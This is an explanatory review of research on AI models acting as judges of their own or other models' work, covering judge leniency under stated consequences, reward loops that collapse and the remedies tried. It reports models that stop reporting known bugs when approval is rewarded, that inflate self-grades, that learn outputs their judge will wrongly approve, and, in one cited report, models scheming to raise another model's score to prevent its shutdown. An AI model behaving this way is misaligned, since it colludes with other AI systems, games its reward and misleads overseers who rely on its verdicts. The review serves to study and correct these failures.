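Gupta and colleagues report that 58 of 72 comparisons with the baseline on HarmBench and WildGuard were lenient, but they count a comparison as lenient even if nothing changed. In their detailed results, the share labelled unsafe fell in 46 comparisons, stayed the same in 10 and rose in 16, so 56 were lenient by that definition. Most of the imbalance comes from HarmBench, which had 30 falls and 3 rises, while WildGuard had 16 falls and 13 rises. The article puts the average fall for each judge and prompt at 2.2 to 3.5 percentage points across the two benchmarks, but the overall average in the detailed results is 1.6 points, with 2.7 on HarmBench and 0.5 on WildGuard.

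The significance test treats the 72 comparisons as independent, but each baseline figure appears in three of them. DeepSeek-V3 labelled one of 150 HarmBench refusals unsafe at baseline and none under the other prompts, so a single response produced three "lenient" results. That change also made the judge more accurate, because refusals are safe.

Repeating the baseline would have shown how much the verdicts vary from run to run. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) reran an unchanged GPT-4.1 judge on 500 prompts. The overall score moved by only about one point, but the outcome changed on 21.2% of prompts. Gupta and colleagues also ran DeepSeek-R1 at a setting that makes its answers partly random. They report a usable verdict in all 18,240 cases, but their detailed results for DeepSeek-R1 on MT-Bench cover only 9 to 13 of the 80 responses for two of the types and none for the other two.

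The baseline prompt also had no neutral sentence to match the added text, which began with "IMPORTANT CONTEXT" and, in two of the three prompts, described a safety program or audit. Extra text can change verdicts even when the verdict has no consequences. *JudgeSense* (2026) found that rewording a request made 25 judges agree less with their own earlier verdicts. In *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), claims that work had succeeded or failed shifted judges' verdicts about twice as much when they appeared in the system prompt as when they appeared in the middle of the record under review.

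Gupta and colleagues add that the bias is invisible, because a keyword search of DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning in 4,560 verdicts found no mention of the consequences. Such a search would miss a reworded reference. It also may not have worked as intended, because it found no matches at all, even for "consequence", "production" and "permanently". Those words ought to turn up now and then when a judge reasons about dangerous requests, even if it ignores the stakes.

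### Whether the judges were protecting another model

Even if the leniency is real, these judges had nothing to gain from it, because the consequences fell on the model that wrote the answers. A judge that wanted to protect that model should have been most lenient when the prompt threatened permanent removal, but the average fall was largest for retraining, at 2.2 points, compared with 1.3 for removal and 1.2 for wider deployment.

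The deployment prompt did not threaten the other model, and it gave a judge concerned about the public a reason to be stricter. Gupta and colleagues had expected that effect. They suggest that training has taught models to avoid conflict in any evaluation that sounds important. That could explain the HarmBench results, but on MT-Bench every judge became harsher on refusals under all three prompts.

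Other evidence also suggests a protective motive. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) reports that some models wrote in their private reasoning about raising another model's score to keep it from being shut down.

Nobody appears to have repeated Gupta and colleagues' experiment, or to have tried a version that offers the judge itself a reward. A simple test would tell one group of judges that those who approve more stay in use, tell a second group that those who reject more stay in use, and give a third group a neutral sentence of the same length. Running each prompt twice would show how much of any difference was noise.

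### Rewarding a judge for approving

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, trained two small models to review short Python functions, half of which contained a planted bug. A model earned a reward b whenever it answered "correct", and nobody checked that answer. This reward is an approval gain, much like the weld inspector's bonus. If the model answered "buggy", it had to supply an input that made the function fail, and it earned r if the input worked and nothing if it didn't.

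On a buggy function, approving earns b for certain. Reporting the bug earns r only if the model finds a working input, which happens with probability p. Reporting therefore pays better on average when

pr/b > 1.

One of the models had a p of 0.735 before this training, so if approval earned 1 point, a proven bug had to earn more than 1.36. The researchers tested the rule on code, logic puzzles and math questions that a model could decline to answer. Many runs below the threshold collapsed, meaning the model ended up giving the unchecked answer to nearly everything, but no run above it did. Some runs just below the threshold recovered because the model got better at proving faults during training. When the researchers instead randomly rewarded attempts to prove faults, at the model's original success rate, every run below the threshold collapsed.

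Raising the reward for proven bugs helped only up to a point. When pr/b was 2, the models still recognized correct functions about as often as before, but when it was 3, they called about half of the correct functions buggy. Similarly, an inspector might reject good welds if the fine for missing defects were too large.

In one of the logic-puzzle settings, a simple classifier that read the model's internal activity could still recover the truth after the model had stopped reporting it. Training therefore seems to have shifted the model's threshold for reporting the truth more than it reduced the model's ability to detect it. All these models were small, and the researchers chose the rewards to produce the conflict.

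In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2025) tested the effect of rewarding models for approving their own work. Two small models answered questions and then graded their own answers from 0 to 1. In one condition the grade was the reward, while in another the reward depended only on the quality of the answer. Because the models graded themselves in both conditions, any difference between the two must come from whether the grade determined the reward.

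The models' grades for their own work exceeded measured quality most in summarization, by about 0.92 when the grades set the reward and by about 0.55 when they didn't. The 0.55 is hard to interpret because the researchers measured quality by word overlap with a reference summary, and a good summary can score low on that. The 0.37 difference is more informative, but part of it comes from worse summaries, since a model rewarded by its own grade has no reason to write well. One model's quality fell to about 0.05, compared with about 0.20 for a version that never graded itself. Models whose grades didn't set the reward showed almost no inflation on simple arithmetic or on judging whether a film review was positive, so ambiguous tasks seem to leave more room for inflated grades.

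### Training a model on its own verdicts

Developers more often use a model's verdicts to reward its answers than to reward the verdicts themselves. An early example is *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024), from Meta and New York University. The researchers first trained Llama 2 70B on a few thousand human-written answers and examples of grading. The model then wrote four answers to each new prompt and scored each one from 0 to 5. The researchers paired the highest- and lowest-scoring answers and trained the model to write answers more like the higher-scoring one. They then repeated the process with the updated model.

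Each version of the model beat the one before. With GPT-4 as the judge, the second version won 55.5% of comparisons against the first and lost 11.7%. The model's rankings of other people's answers also agreed slightly more with human rankings, up from 78.7% to 81.7%. But its own answers more than doubled in length, and AI judges are known to favor longer answers. The researchers left open whether more rounds of training would teach the model to exploit its own scoring.

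A judge that is equally generous to every answer does no harm in this loop, because each pair depends only on which answer scored higher. Authors' optimism about their own papers cancels out in the same way when they rank those papers. But the model may still learn to write wrong answers that score well.

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained a model using rewards based on its own answers. The model answered each math problem 32 times, and every answer that matched the most common one earned a reward. At first this worked about as well as training on the true answers. On the largest set of problems, accuracy on separate tests peaked after about 400 to 600 training steps, then collapsed just as the self-assigned reward jumped. The model had learned to give nearly the same final answer to every problem, so its 32 answers agreed and earned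 the reward whether or not they were correct.

Ding (2026) explains in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* why this collapse happens only when training uses many problems. The problems share the model's parameters, so a push toward one answer on some problems can spread to the others and grow. Removing this shared influence in a small model prevented the collapse.

Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, used a more direct verdict. After solving a grade-school math problem, their model was asked "Is the answer correct?" and was rewarded more the higher the probability it gave to "Yes". Its accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, nearly matching a model trained on true answers. With much longer training, accuracy fell sharply while the reward kept rising, and the solutions became full of stock assertions that the answer had to be right.

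In shorter runs, accuracy also began to fall with two fixed-parameter judges from other model families. A loop can therefore fail even if the judge never becomes more lenient, because the model that writes the answers learns what the judge will approve.

### What outside checks changed

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026), a small Qwen3 model wrote four answers to each grade-school math problem and accepted or rejected each one. Training favored the answers it accepted. The instructions left the model little room to reason, which kept its accuracy low. Zhou checked the answers against a key that the model was not given. After two rounds of training, the model accepted 94% of its answers, up from 72%, but the share that were correct stayed at about 20%.

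The judge's pass rate can exceed the model's true accuracy by at most the share of answers that are wrong. A model right 20% of the time can overstate its accuracy by up to 80 points, but one right 95% of the time can overstate it by only 5. When Zhou let the model reason at length, its accuracy was about 84% and the judge's pass rate was 9 points higher. Self-assigned scores are therefore riskiest on work the model usually gets wrong.

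Zhou also had other judges assess the model's answers before and after a round of training. The table shows how many wrong answers each judge accepted.

| Judge | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself (Qwen3-4B) | 65% | 91% |
| A larger model from the same family (Qwen3-14B) | 57% | 77% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma, if all three accept | 44% | 55% |

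Training had made the wrong answers harder to catch for every judge, including judges from other families. Using the unanimous panel as the reward made this worse, and the panel then accepted 73% of the wrong answers. Rentschler and Roberts also found that averaging the verdicts of four models did not prevent the late collapse.

Using some known answers worked better. Shafayat and colleagues tested the model on a small set of problems with known answers, so they could stop training when its performance peaked. When Rentschler and Roberts showed the judge the true answers to 10% of the training problems, accuracy stayed stable. With 1%, it fell only slightly. As with Gujarat's back-checks, checking a small share of the work affected the rest.

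Zhou's best remedy was to make the judge write down its own answer first, which required no answer key. The judge then accepted 1.2% of the wrong answers, compared with 72% when the instructions told it to work out the answer again before deciding. It could solve 93% of these problems, so it had the knowledge to reject the wrong answers but didn't use it when it started from the answer it was given.

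This remedy depends on the judge being able to do the task. When Zhou had judges pick from 16 attempts at programming problems, writing a solution first made the smallest judge worse. For a larger judge, it reduced the gap between the judge's pass rate and the true pass rate from 38 points to 23. The remedy also suits problems with a single short answer better than essays or long reports. The inflation itself appeared in only three of five runs with a Gemma model.

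### Rewarding an honest report separately

A developer can also reward a model for describing its own work accurately. OpenAI has tried this with "confessions", in which a model reports on the answer it has just given and is rewarded for the report's honesty separately from the answer. If admitting a fault can't reduce the reward for the answer, the model gains nothing by hiding the fault.

Shao, Luo and colleagues at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek applied a similar idea to mathematical proofs in *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025). When they asked an earlier model to write a proof and assess it in one reply, it tended to claim success even when a separate AI verifier easily found flaws. They then trained the model to grade its own proofs, with the verifier scoring both the proof and the self-assessment. The proof's score made up 76% of the reward. The other 24% depended on how closely the model's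 grade matched the verifier's and on whether the faults it listed were real. The table shows the reward if the written assessment is otherwise sound.

| Proof | Model's grade for it | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | 1.00 |
| Correct | 0 | 0.76 |
| Wrong | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong | 0 | 0.24 |

Claiming that a wrong proof is correct gains the model nothing and lowers its reward by 0.24. After training, the model could usually identify real problems in the proofs it failed to complete. The verifier scored the attempts that the model itself graded highest well above the average. Human experts gave the model's proofs 118 out of 120 points on the 2024 Putnam, a hard university mathematics competition. The main experiments don't include a version trained without the reward for self-assessment, so they can't show how much that reward contributed.

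The reward also encourages a model to claim success when it is far from certain. If a proof is either right or wrong, a model that thinks its proof has a 60% chance of being right gets a higher reward on average by grading it 1 than by grading it 0. A mathematician who wants to rely only on proofs that are 90% likely to be right would need the model to state its confidence or to be trained with a larger penalty for false claims.

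The verifier and the proof writer came from the same line of training, with each new writer starting from the latest verifier. If both overlook the same kind of gap in a proof, the writer will honestly report that the proof is complete, since it can report only the faults it detects, and the verifier will give that report full marks.

*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) found that many models can tell their right answers from their wrong ones well, but that reward-based training leaves their stated confidence unreliable. A short extra round of training on examples cut one model's average gap between confidence and accuracy from about 16 points to 3 without reducing its accuracy. *Self-Evaluation Is Already There* (2026) used a similar second step. After a short phase of reward-based training improved the answers, the researchers trained only the part of the reply that contains the self-assessment.

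Honesty about small mistakes may carry over to more serious matters. In *Spilling the Beans* (2025), researchers trained GPT-4.1 on examples of admitting factual errors, and the model then tended to reveal a hidden objective when asked. The training used examples rather than rewards, so the result doesn't show that rewarding honesty would have the same effect.

A model might also learn to be honest only when it expects to be graded on honesty. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) gave models different beliefs about whether the grader rewarded honesty or finishing the task. These beliefs changed an OpenAI model's willingness to lie much more late in its training than earlier. A developer who rewards honest reports should therefore also test the model when it has reason to believe that only finishing the task counts.
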